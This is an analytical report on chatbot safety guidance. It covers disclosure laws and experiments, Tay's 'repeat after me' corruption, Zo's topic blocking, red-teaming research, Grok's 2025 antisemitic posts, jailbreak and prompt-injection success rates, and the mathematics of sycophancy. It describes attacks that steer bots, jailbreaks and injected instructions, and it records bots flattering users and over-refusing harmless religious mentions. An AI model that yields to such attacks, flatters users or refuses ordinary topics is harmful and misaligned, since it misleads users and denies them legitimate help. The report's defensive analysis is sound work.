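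California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) exempts bots that only do customer service, the kind Microsoft and Salesforce wrote their advice for. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. An earlier draft would have required a notice at the start of every conversation and a reminder every three hours for all users, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. In the final version, only users the operator knows are minors get the reminders, which also tell them to take a break. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* noted.

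"Knows" is a weak word here, since an operator that never asks a user's age may not know it. California addressed this problem on 10 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It was one of several child-safety laws Newsom signed, which reportedly include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

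JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states that year, and 16 states that had passed one by the end of July. It also argues that there is no policy benefit in separating "AI companions" from general chatbots that people use for company, because the technology and the risks are the same.

The EU requires no notice when it is obvious that the system is an AI, and California requires one for adults only where a reasonable person would be misled, so both rules are meant to prevent deception. New York requires a notice even when the user downloaded an app advertised as an AI girlfriend, which makes sense only if a reminder can help people who already know they are talking to a machine.

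### Effects of disclosure in experiments

The largest early test produced evidence against the companies' claim that disclosure builds trust. Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. When the bot did not reveal what it was, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it revealed this before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers thought the disclosed bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though the calls followed a tightly structured script. Purchases fell less when the bot disclosed later in the call or when customers had experience with AI.

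Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found a similar penalty in a game. About 700 people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Bots that people took for humans were better than real humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players learned that their partner was a bot.

Shi and colleagues (2020) tested a chatbot that asked for donations to charity. They randomly assigned 790 people to one of eight versions, which combined two identity labels (human or bot) with four strategies for asking questions before the request. People who believed they had talked to a human were more likely to donate. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the assigned labels would be, because the beliefs were not randomly assigned, and someone who is moved by a conversation may also be readier to believe that a person was behind it. The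 study is still a useful warning that users may not believe the label they see.

All three experiments used bots from before ChatGPT. With LLMs, the results depend on what researchers measure. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people supportive replies that an AI had written, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. People rated the same replies as more empathetic when they believed a human had sent them.

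Disclosing that a machine wrote an argument seems to make it less persuasive by a much smaller amount. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

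This experiment clearly distinguishes between knowing that a message came from an AI and being influenced by it. But people read a single message rather than having a conversation, and the word "expert" may have given the AI some authority. The non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small effect, though an effect close to the size of the one in the sales calls would have been hard to miss.

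The most likely explanation for the difference is what people could do with the information. A customer who hears that a machine is calling can hang up before the sales pitch, but someone reading an argument already has it, and a label doesn't make it any better or worse. If this is right, disclosure works mainly by giving people a chance to leave, and does little for those who stay. That matters more with LLMs, because they are persuasive and hundreds of millions of people now start the conversation themselves.

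The sales experiment also helps explain why advice was not enough. Microsoft may be right that a company loses trust in the long run if customers discover a hidden bot, but a sales manager who looked at that month's figures would have had a strong reason not to disclose the bot.

### Reminders every three hours

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use companion chatbots, argued in early 2026 that compulsory reminders that a bot is not human could do harm. Most people who seek out a companion bot already know what it is, so they learn nothing from the reminder. Many confide in it because it is not human and won't judge them or gossip. If an isolated person feels supported only by the bot, repeated reminders may make them lonelier. Their gravest worry was that the reminders might make someone in distress want to leave the human world to be with the bot.

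Reminders could still help, because someone who knew they were talking to a machine when they downloaded the app may not keep that in mind four hours into an emotional conversation, particularly if they are a child or the persona insists that it is real. An LLM playing a character may well insist on this, because a human would, and the reminder then corrects a false statement that the user has just read. California's reminder also tells minors to take a break, which could help even if reminding them that they are talking to a machine does not.

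California's final version, which requires automatic reminders only for known minors, looks better than New York's because the objection to reminders is strongest for lonely adults and the reply is strongest for children. But there is little evidence on either side. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo drew on research about companion users in general rather than on trials of the reminders, and a reminder that interrupts a conversation about suicide might have quite different effects from one that interrupts a role-play. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing adult users in the two states.

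### Grades for deception and for influence

The guidance on preventing deception is rated "foreseen". Walsh, Salesforce and the Forum all named the harm. Walsh identified people's readiness to overrate machines as a cause, and Salesforce identified the names, pictures and job titles that encourage it. Notifying users still works as a remedy if the notice is part of the screen or the recorded introduction and doesn't depend on the model's own words, which a user or an operator can change. The fact that scammers ignore the rule isn't evidence against the remedy. Microsoft's second guideline would be rated only "partly foreseen" on its own, because it gave no cause. Walsh's warning came more than seven years before the GPT-4 test in March 2023, and the Spring '21 edition of Salesforce's manual came about two years before it.

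The British group and Walsh get a lower grade on limiting influence and attachment, "partly foreseen", with a lead time of about twelve years for the group and seven for Walsh. Both foresaw that people would become attached to machines, and the British group also foresaw that somebody might profit from it. They attributed the attachment to the machines' charisma and people's eagerness to respond to it. They had most faith in reminding people that the machine is a machine, but people can be persuaded by a bot, or love one, while knowing exactly what it is. The other half of the British rule, against designing robots to exploit vulnerable users, would do more, but the group offered no test for when a design does that.

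Microsoft's and Salesforce's disclosure rules missed this second aim. They treated disclosure as a way to win customers' trust, and did not address the risk that users might trust a bot too much after it had told them it was a machine.

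## Hostile users, from Tay to jailbreaks

Disclosure protects people who might mistake a bot for a human, but other users know they are talking to a machine and want to see it misbehave. The best-known early case is Tay, the chatbot Microsoft shut down in March 2016. Much of the later advice about hostile users stems from that case.

### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company already had a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and wanted to know whether something similar would work in a very different culture. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, the developers built Tay from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians.

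Microsoft had taken precautions with Tay. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology that the executive Peter Lee wrote two days after the launch, mentions a lot of filtering, user studies with varied groups of people, and stress tests under a range of conditions. Tay also gave safe, prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police. But Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", and tests with that aim reveal little about what hostile users can do.

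Within hours, somebody posted a link to Tay on the message board 4chan and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, as O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter of a handbook on LLM security, recounts. Tay was soon denying the Holocaust, calling for lynchings and praising Hitler. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) describes a user tweeting that Jews had probably carried out the 11 September 2001 attacks, and Tay soon tweeting the same claim without the "probably". Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets, couldn't keep up, and took Tay offline after less than 16 hours.

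The easiest trick was the command "repeat after me", which made Tay tweet whatever the user typed next. A Zeus News report, based on a search through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written. Others were not copies, such as Tay's reply to someone who asked whether the Holocaust had happened. Tay answered that it was made up and added an emoji of clapping hands.

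Microsoft gave two explanations. Its first statement, which Fortune (2016) quoted, blamed learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Lee's apology instead blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability in Tay, and admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not say what the oversight was, as Fortune pointed out. (A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. It got stuck in a loop, tweeting several times a second that somebody was too fast and should take a rest.)

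### Teaching a bot and steering it

Users can corrupt a chatbot in two ways. They can steer it, so that it replies to them with something vile, or they can teach it, so that it later says something vile to somebody else. If θ stands for everything the bot has stored, including its parameters and any saved phrases, the difference is:

- Steering: P(vile reply | hostile message, θ) is high, and θ stays the same.
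- Teaching: hostile messages turn θ into θ′, and P(vile reply | innocent message, θ′) is higher than P(vile reply | innocent message, θ).

"Repeat after me" is steering, because the bot only has to copy the message in front of it. To show that users had also taught Tay, someone would have had to ask it the same innocent questions early and late in its short run and compare the answers. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Tay's reply about the Holocaust could have come from something it picked up that day or from its original training data. Henderson and colleagues took the second view, and wrote that the slurs had been present in the content Tay was trained on.

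Walker (2016), writing for the magazine *Reason* the day after the launch, distinguished the two causes. He called the repeat command a poorly conceived piece of programming, and added that Tay was also supposed to learn from its conversations. Later accounts often treated the two causes as one. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, has an entry on Tay, which PromptRiskDB reproduces. According to the entry, people used the repeat command to skew Tay's dataset, after which Tay produced offensive language unprompted to innocent users. An earlier version, hosted by Hack Liberty, cites Lee's apology as its source, but that claim isn't in the apology. The closest statement there is a general remark that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people".

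flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a post on a security blog, argues for a quite different cause. On this account the command was a leftover rule from ALICE, an open-source library for scripted chatbots, and Microsoft's quality control failed to remove it. The evidence is an analysis by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, who worked from Tay's behaviour and not from its code. If he was right, the most famous example of a machine corrupted by learning was to a large extent a fault in a script, and an editor could have fixed it by deleting a rule.

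Microsoft seems never to have said whether the command was a deliberate feature, whether Tay updated itself from users' tweets during those 16 hours, or what share of its offensive tweets were copies. The answers affect what lessons can be drawn from the case, because preventing a chatbot from learning from users does not prevent users from steering what it says.

### The lessons builders drew

Builders took four main precautions after Tay. They filtered messages and replies, blocked sensitive topics, limited bots to narrow tasks, and stopped them from learning from the public without supervision.

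| Precaution | Against teaching | Against steering |
|---|---|---|
| Filter messages and replies | Keeps out the bad examples that the filter recognises | Stops the bad replies that the filter recognises |
| Block topics | Keeps out lessons on those topics | Works if the user mentions the topic in a recognisable way |
| Confine the bot to a narrow job | Leaves users little to teach | Works if the bot has no words for anything else |
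| Stop unsupervised learning | Works | No effect |

Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, described a good version of the last precaution in the Quartz article *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. The company's bots could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything they would carry over to conversations with other people. Kunze said that 4chan trolls had organised several failed attempts to corrupt Mitsuku, the company's best-known bot.

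Most LLM chatbots follow this advice in a way, since their parameters do not change during conversations. But developers train later versions on users' conversations and ratings, which can corrupt a model more slowly by rewarding it for pleasing people.

Lee drew one lesson that is hard to reconcile with the others. He wrote that nobody could predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that doing AI right required testing with many people, "often in public forums". Microsoft was more cautious in practice. It first released Tay's successor, Zo, only on Kik, a messaging app with a mid-sized audience, as Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* noted. In the fourth of its ten guidelines, published in 2018, the company told developers to respect cultural norms and guard against misuse, mainly by restricting the bot to its job.

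### Zo and the bar mitzvah

Microsoft built Zo to chat with teenagers about anything they liked, so it could not confine the bot to one job and blocked topics instead. Zo avoided politics and racism at its launch in December 2016, according to BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, but it told a reporter that it liked to "plan world domination".

A writer for Quartz chatted with Zo for more than a year to find out what the blocking did. Zo answered the message "I get bullied sometimes" sympathetically and asked what had happened. It answered "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" with "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". Zo dismissed a remark that a song had played at the writer's bar mitzvah, but not a mention of church on Sunday. If the writer persisted with a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation.

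This kind of block reacts to a word regardless of context, and most people who use the word are not trolls. Suppose that five in every hundred messages mentioning a bar mitzvah were hostile, which is surely an overestimate. The block would then reject 95 harmless messages to stop five hostile ones. It would also rebuff some people repeatedly, because Jewish and Muslim teenagers have more reason than others to use such words. After Quartz contacted Microsoft, Zo became a little more tolerant of some words and would first try to change the subject.

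The blocking did not always work either. In July 2017, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent", although Microsoft had programmed it to avoid religion. It also commented on Osama bin Laden. The reporter had apparently been asking about healthcare. Microsoft said it had taken action to stop such replies.

So topic blocking hurt ordinary users, while some offensive replies still got through. It does little harm in a pizza bot, since few customers want to discuss religion while ordering, but it does more harm the broader a chatbot's job is. An LLM assistant has the broadest job of all, and if it refused to discuss religion, it couldn't help with a lot of history homework.

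### Attacking the bot before the public does

Researchers meanwhile tested how easily a chatbot's replies could be disrupted, and whether deliberate attacks could make it more robust. Henderson and colleagues began with accidental variations in input. They used two chatbots, one trained on Reddit discussions of films and the other on Reddit discussions of politics. For each chatbot they took 20 sentences, and for each sentence they made 1,000 versions with one character changed, plus six paraphrases. They measured how close in meaning the new sentences and the bot's replies were to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same.

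| Chatbot and change | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Films, one character | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Films, paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Politics, one character | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Politics, paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In one example, the films bot called *Mad Max* okay and very decent. When the researchers reworded the question (and, by accident or design, wrote the title as *Max Mad*), the bot said it was one of its favourite films of all time. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated replies would score, and nobody in this test was trying to provoke the bot. But the result means that testing one sentence reveals little about how the bot will answer similar ones, so a hostile user can keep rewording a sentence until a version works. Henderson and colleagues suggested generating such examples and training the bot on them.

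In 2019, Facebook's researchers let people do the attacking. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, adapted a method for testing secure software:

1. Build a detector of offensive messages, starting with comments from Wikipedia.
2. Pay people to break it by writing messages that they consider offensive and the detector passes as safe.
3. Fix it by training a new detector on the messages that got through.
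4. Repeat.

Each player could score up to five points a round, with two tries for each point. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the later rounds, players had to fool the original detector as well as the new one. This added requirement hardly affected the scores, because less than 1% of all messages fooled the new detector but not the old one.

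The attackers changed their language as the detector improved. When people were simply asked for offensive messages, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity. In the adversarial rounds the share fell to 2.6% and then lower, because attackers turned to figures of speech, negation and remarks that were insulting only to someone who knew a certain fact. A detector trained on ordinary insults scored 41.8 out of 100 on these messages, compared with 67.6 for one trained on the attacks. Training on the attacks also made the detector somewhat worse at its original task of judging Wikipedia comments.

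The researchers then put the messages into conversations, and the players' average rose again to 2.89. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" seems friendly until the reader learns that it answers someone who asked whether to hurt themselves. Three rounds of hardening had prepared the detector for single messages, and the players found a new weakness once the messages were part of a conversation.

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, studied the bot's messages instead of people's. Paid workers tried to goad several chatbots into unsafe replies, producing 5,784 conversations with about 79,000 messages in total. Workers succeeded more often when the researchers told them to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing, and they improved with practice.

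The team then compared defences on 180 new conversations of this kind, with three people judging each reply. Only 55% of replies from Facebook's best chatbot at the time were safe. The figure rose to 87.2% when a detector screened both the user's messages and the bot's replies, and the bot changed the subject whenever the detector flagged one. With a detector trained on the new attacks, it was 94.4%. People found the protected bot about as engaging as the unprotected one.

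Xu and colleagues also explained why cleaning the training data isn't enough. A bot trained without examples of abuse hasn't learned how to respond to it, and because such models tend to copy their input, it may repeat the insult. Their detector for sensitive topics resembles Zo's blocking, but it classified passages of conversation instead of matching listed words. It covered politics, religion, drugs, sex and medical advice, all of which people want to ask an assistant about.

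A safe rate of 94.4% is good against a worker with a fixed task, and much less good against someone with a free evening. If every attempt were independent and failed to provoke the bot with probability 0.944, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.944ⁿ

which is about 44% for ten attempts and 90% for forty. Real attempts are not independent, and people learn from their failures, so this probably understates what a persistent attacker could do.

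Dinan and colleagues' 2021 paper on releasing chatbots distinguishes the "instigator (Tay) effect", in which a bot starts the offence, from the "yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect", in which it goes along with the user's. Tay is a poor example of an instigator, because its "repeat after me" tweets parroted users' words, as ELIZA did. The two categories are still useful, because a bot that never starts trouble may readily join in. In a test the paper cites, Zo replied "Heck women:(" to a complaint that women exaggerate their problems at work.

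### Grok in July 2025

Nine years after Tay, another chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on the same social network, by then renamed X. Grok is an LLM chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it answers users who tag it in a post. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. By 8 July, it was calling itself "MechaHitler", as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. It made insinuations about a Jewish surname, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, it named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into making worse statements.

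Over that weekend, xAI had told Grok in its written instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The company removed this line on the Tuesday, and many people thought it was the cause. In a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, xAI instead blamed outdated code that was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones. It said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

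The outdated code also contained instructions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about LLMs, reproduced xAI's account of how it identified the lines responsible through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions. The lines told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to set aside its core values to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

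Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That is true, but it leaves out xAI's role. By xAI's account, users supplied the hateful content, and the company had instructed Grok to match their tone.

Of the precautions builders took after Tay, the ban on live learning could not have helped with Grok, because nobody needed to change the model. A general assistant could not be limited to a narrow job. Topic blocking would have stopped some of the posts, with drawbacks like Zo's, but xAI had deliberately moved in the other direction. A filter on finished replies was the precaution most likely to have worked, since praise for Hitler is easy to detect. During the incident, the Grok account announced that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that any earlier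 filter was weak or absent.

The guidance written after Tay contained less about hostile or careless instructions from the company itself. A bad line in a script produces one bad reply, which a proofreader can catch, but a line about tone in an LLM's instructions can change replies on every subject and may look harmless on paper. "Reflect the tone of the post", for example, is decent advice for a bot that answers football fans. Of the early advice, the World Economic Forum framework's recommendation to test a bot again after every update best fits this problem. In May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in answers about baseball, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised to stop employees from making changes without review. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked what had come of this promise,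 and whether the company's tests before either update had shown any warning signs.

### From bad language to bad help

Tay's tweets did damage because people read them. An LLM that follows instructions on almost any subject can also do damage by helping someone commit fraud, break into a computer or make a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is input that gets round the refusal. Users were trading jailbreaks within days of ChatGPT's release.

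Like the trolls who targeted Tay, a user attempting a jailbreak looks for words that make the bot do what its makers don't want. Trolls posted screenshots of Tay to cause embarrassment, but someone who has got real help with a crime has a reason to keep quiet, so that the method keeps working. The reply is also harder to judge. A detector can recognise a slur from the text alone, but accurate chemistry may help a student or a poisoner, and neither a filter nor a human reader can always determine which of them asked.

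Preference training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones, and a jailbreak exploits requests where these goals conflict. A pizza-ordering bot doesn't have this conflict because it can't give dangerous help. The early advice to keep bots narrow would therefore prevent jailbreaks very well, but it would also rule out the general-purpose chatbots that people wanted.

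Hostile instructions can also come from somebody other than the user. People now ask chatbots to summarise web pages, sort their email and carry out tasks online, and the websites and messages involved may contain text addressed to the model. ELIZA kept its script separate from the conversation, and changing the script took a special editing command. An LLM receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. It is trained to give them different weight, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

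| | Offensive output | Jailbreak | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | The user | Whoever wrote the document |
| Who suffers | Readers, and the company's reputation | People outside the conversation | Usually the user |
| Who notices | Everyone, if the bot posts in public | Often nobody | The user, perhaps too late |

Security specialists took some time to adjust. In November 2023, MITRE and Microsoft added weaknesses specific to generative AI to the ATLAS catalogue (MITRE, 2023). The O'Reilly handbook calls Tay one of the first examples of a vulnerability specific to language models. If the repeat command was a leftover rule, Tay is a poor example, because a scripted bot from the 1990s would have had the same fault.

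### How well the defences hold

Measurements since 2025 show that defences have improved but are still incomplete. In early 2025, Anthropic reported on a system that screens both users' messages and the model's replies, much as Xu and colleagues had proposed for chit-chat. It cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing very few additional ordinary requests. In a public contest that February, a few participants still got past every stage. A version that needs less computation followed in January 2026. Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, and the system refused about one ordinary request in 2,000.

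The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had got past the safeguards of every system it had examined, though the effort varied greatly. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which governments commissioned from a large group of researchers, also found that some attacks had become harder but that users could still sometimes get harmful answers.

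Defences against injected instructions are weaker. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute tested an AI agent that handled tasks such as email. The strongest attack already in use succeeded 11% of the time, while a new one that the testers devised for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Facebook's researchers saw the same pattern when they moved from single messages to conversations, where a defence that had looked strong was strong only against the old attacks. In one set of the agent tests, making 25 attempts also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

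Later models resist attacks better. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on its newest model in a web browser succeeded about 1% of the time, which it said was still a meaningful risk. Even a low rate matters when an assistant reads thousands of pages, since any of them could contain an attack. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people.

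### Grades for offensive output and for jailbreaks

On offensive output, Microsoft's 2018 guidance is rated "partly foreseen". It warned that users would deliberately provoke a bot into offensive output, but its main remedy was to give the bot a narrow job, which a general assistant can't have. The lead time is four years, counted to 2022, when users got ChatGPT to write code that judged scientists by race and sex within a week of its release. The warning deserves modest credit as a forecast because it came after Tay.

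The Facebook research on the same harm is rated "foreseen", as a research warning with a lead time of two to three years. It identified both causes, the human conversations in the training data and the people who set out to exploit the bot. Its remedies were to attack the bot before release, train it on the successful attacks and screen both sides of the conversation. LLM developers now do all three. xAI's announcement during the Grok incident suggests that it hadn't applied these remedies properly, so the incident probably isn't evidence against them.

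This report rates the guidance on jailbreaks "missed". Microsoft did tell developers to guard against misuse, which includes jailbreaks, but its explanation was about bots that say offensive things. A reader in 2018 could not have learned from it to prepare for a bot that gives a criminal competent help. The Facebook research is rated "partly foreseen", with a lead time of about two years. It dealt more with offence than with dangerous help, but Facebook's researchers expected users to search for weaknesses, and their methods make jailbreaks take more time and effort. DeepMind's list of December 2021 did include malicious use, but by then GPT-3 had already shown what such models could do.

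The guidance also missed injected instructions, because it covered only the bot and the person talking to it. Programmers were discussing the problem as "prompt injection" in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT came out. They identified the harm and its cause but had no reliable remedy, so their warning counts as "partly foreseen", with a lead time of months.

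## Chatbots that agree with and flatter their users

A user with no hostile intent can also get harmful replies, because a chatbot may agree with a mistaken belief or praise a poor plan. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with, flattering or validating users even when this is inaccurate or against the users' interests. Sycophancy publicly embarrassed OpenAI in April 2025. Psychologists had tested flattery by computers 28 years earlier, and some of them offered the result to designers as a tip.

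### The Animal Game

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, wanted to know whether people respond to flattery from a computer as they do to flattery from a person. They had 41 students play a guessing game, which Chiasson (2004), in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, describes in detail:

1. The student thought of an animal, and the computer tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions.
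2. The computer usually guessed wrong. It then asked the student to suggest a question that would help it next time.
3. In two of the three groups, the computer praised the suggestion. In the third, it only asked the student to begin the next round.
4. After twelve rounds, the student answered questions about the experience on ten-point scales.

The two praised groups differed only in what the researchers had told them. One group believed that the computer was comparing their suggestions with those of hundreds of other players, while the other knew that the praise was random.

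Even though the praise was random, students in the flattery group felt better, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the game more and liked the computer more than students who got no praise. Their answers resembled those of students who thought the praise was sincere. But with about 14 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between flattery and sincere praise, so the comparison with no praise is more reliable.

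The students knew that they were dealing with a machine and that its compliments meant nothing, but the flattery still affected them, so a disclosure notice is unlikely to do much against it. An LLM's compliments are also harder to dismiss than those in the Animal Game because they refer to what the user wrote.

According to Chiasson, a version of the experiment with criticism found that people dismissed criticism when they knew it was random, but accepted random praise.

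Flattery does have limits. Psychologists had found that lavish praise for a very easy task can backfire, because adults take it as a sign that the speaker thinks little of them. When Chiasson tested praise on children, they responded positively whether or not the computer praised them, and the thesis concluded that written praise was of little use in software for children. (Campanella-Bracken had found the opposite in 2000, with children aged eight to ten.)

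### Praise as a design principle

The Animal Game belonged to a larger project at Stanford University. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass wrote that they took findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer and ran the experiments again. One of their predictions was that "people will like computers that flatter them".

That sentence is a prediction rather than advice, but Reeves and Nass were writing for designers as well as psychologists, and each of the later chapters, including the one on flattery, has design rules. They also built a spelling checker that sometimes praised users for spelling difficult words correctly. In an interview about the book, Nass recommended random kindness to software designers, arguing that people respond to praise even when it is undeserved and even though they deny that it matters to them.

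Nass and Reeves had consulted for Microsoft, IBM and Hewlett-Packard. In their conference tutorial, *Social and Natural Interfaces*, Nass and Reeves (1997) promised designers more than 100 guidelines. One of the sample questions was "When should computers flatter a user?", which implies that they sometimes should. The tutorial also covered when social and natural interfaces might be undesirable.

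Fogg made the recommendation explicit in his 2003 textbook *Persuasive Technology*, which has a section on persuading through praise. *Can Digital Personal Assistants persuade people to exercise?* (Paay, Kjeldskov and colleagues, 2022) quotes the book's "Principle of Praise": by offering praise in words, images, symbols or sounds, a computer can make users "more open to persuasion". The principle doesn't require users to have earned the praise. Paay and colleagues built a voice assistant called Ida and tried the principle on 48 people doing exercises. Praise mainly reassured beginners.

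A later manual, *Persuasive Systems Design* (Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa, 2009), was more careful. It also listed praise among its design principles, but called for feedback based on what the user had done, such as reaching an exercise goal. This requires a system to check the user's actions before praising them.

Reeves and Nass apparently saw no conflict between flattery and honesty. Elsewhere in the book, they told designers to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, the first of which is to say what is true. They thought computers already did well on this rule, because "at least they tell the truth". This was reasonable in 1996. A spelling checker that says "well done" too often does no harm, because it can't endorse a user's personal decisions, such as leaving a job.

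### Yea-sayers and a machine that pleases

By 2021, chatbots could agree with people even if no one had designed them to. Dinan and colleagues described a "yea-sayer" effect, in which a bot goes along with a user's offensive remark. The evidence for it came largely from 2019 tests by Nayeon Lee and colleagues of how two public chatbots responded to statements known to be sexist or racist. Zo's sympathetic reply to the complaint about women at work came from these tests. The analysis was qualitative, so it shows that the bots sometimes agreed, but not how often.

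The harm depends on the message being answered, so filtering replies in isolation or cleaning the training data doesn't reliably prevent it. Dinan and colleagues concluded that a bot needs to understand language well enough to recognise a dangerous situation, so it can respond sensibly, for example by consulting a human expert.

LLMs understand language far better than Zo did, but they still agree too much. An LLM will often answer a neutral question correctly, then give a different answer when the user hints at the one they want. Better understanding even helps a model flatter users, because it can pick up the hint and write a convincing argument for the wrong conclusion. Improving language understanding therefore remedies the yea-sayer effect but not sycophancy, although the two look similar from the outside.

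The same paper came closer to the later problem in its discussion of companion chatbots. Dinan and colleagues described an imaginary system that says whatever its users would like best, although this feeds an unhealthy habit. They did not decide whether governments should regulate such a system like a drug or users should judge for themselves. They suggested that well-chosen defaults could make it easier for people to do what was probably better for them, but did not say what a good default would be for a chatbot. Elsewhere, they pointed out that researchers usually score chatbots on how human or engaging they seem, and that none of these scores accounts for safety.

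Henderson and colleagues raised the general problem in 2017. Unlike a bot that books tables, which can aim to finish the booking in as few turns as possible, a bot meant to engage people has no obvious goal. They warned, with Tay as their example, that a badly specified reward can be "catastrophic", especially if the bot learns from live users. They did not mention flattery or agreement, so a developer could have learned from the paper only that rewarding engagement might go wrong somehow.

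### From a slight preference to a habit

Preference training gives a chatbot a reward of this kind. The Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns raters' choices into scores, usually called rewards. If a share *P* of raters prefer reply A to reply B, A's score is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) higher than B's.

In the standard version, the developer then trains the chatbot to maximise the average score minus the penalty for moving away from the original model:

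average score − β × average of ln(new probability / original probability)

A large β makes change expensive and keeps the chatbot close to the original, while a small β lets it chase the score. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another brings no further gain. This requires s − β × ln(new probability / original probability) to be the same for every reply, which gives

new probability of a reply = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

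Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user describes a quarrel, the original model is equally likely to side with the user or disagree, and 60% of raters prefer the reply that sides with the user.

1. The agreeing reply scores ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other.
2. With β = 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of exp(0.41 / 0.5), or 2.25, so the chatbot now agrees about 69% of the time.
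3. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 58, and the chatbot agrees about 98% of the time.

So a modest preference among raters can become near-certain behaviour in the chatbot, although four raters in ten wanted the other reply. The same calculation for other levels of preference shows how much depends on the raters:

| Raters who prefer the agreeing reply | Chatbot agrees, β = 1 | Chatbot agrees, β = 0.5 | Chatbot agrees, β = 0.1 |
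|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

If raters lean slightly towards the honest reply, as in the first row, the same training makes the chatbot more honest than they are. Preference training therefore doesn't produce sycophancy by itself. It exaggerates whatever raters prefer, and the outcome depends on whether they reward agreement. (Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and real replies differ in many ways at once, so nobody should expect these exact percentages.)

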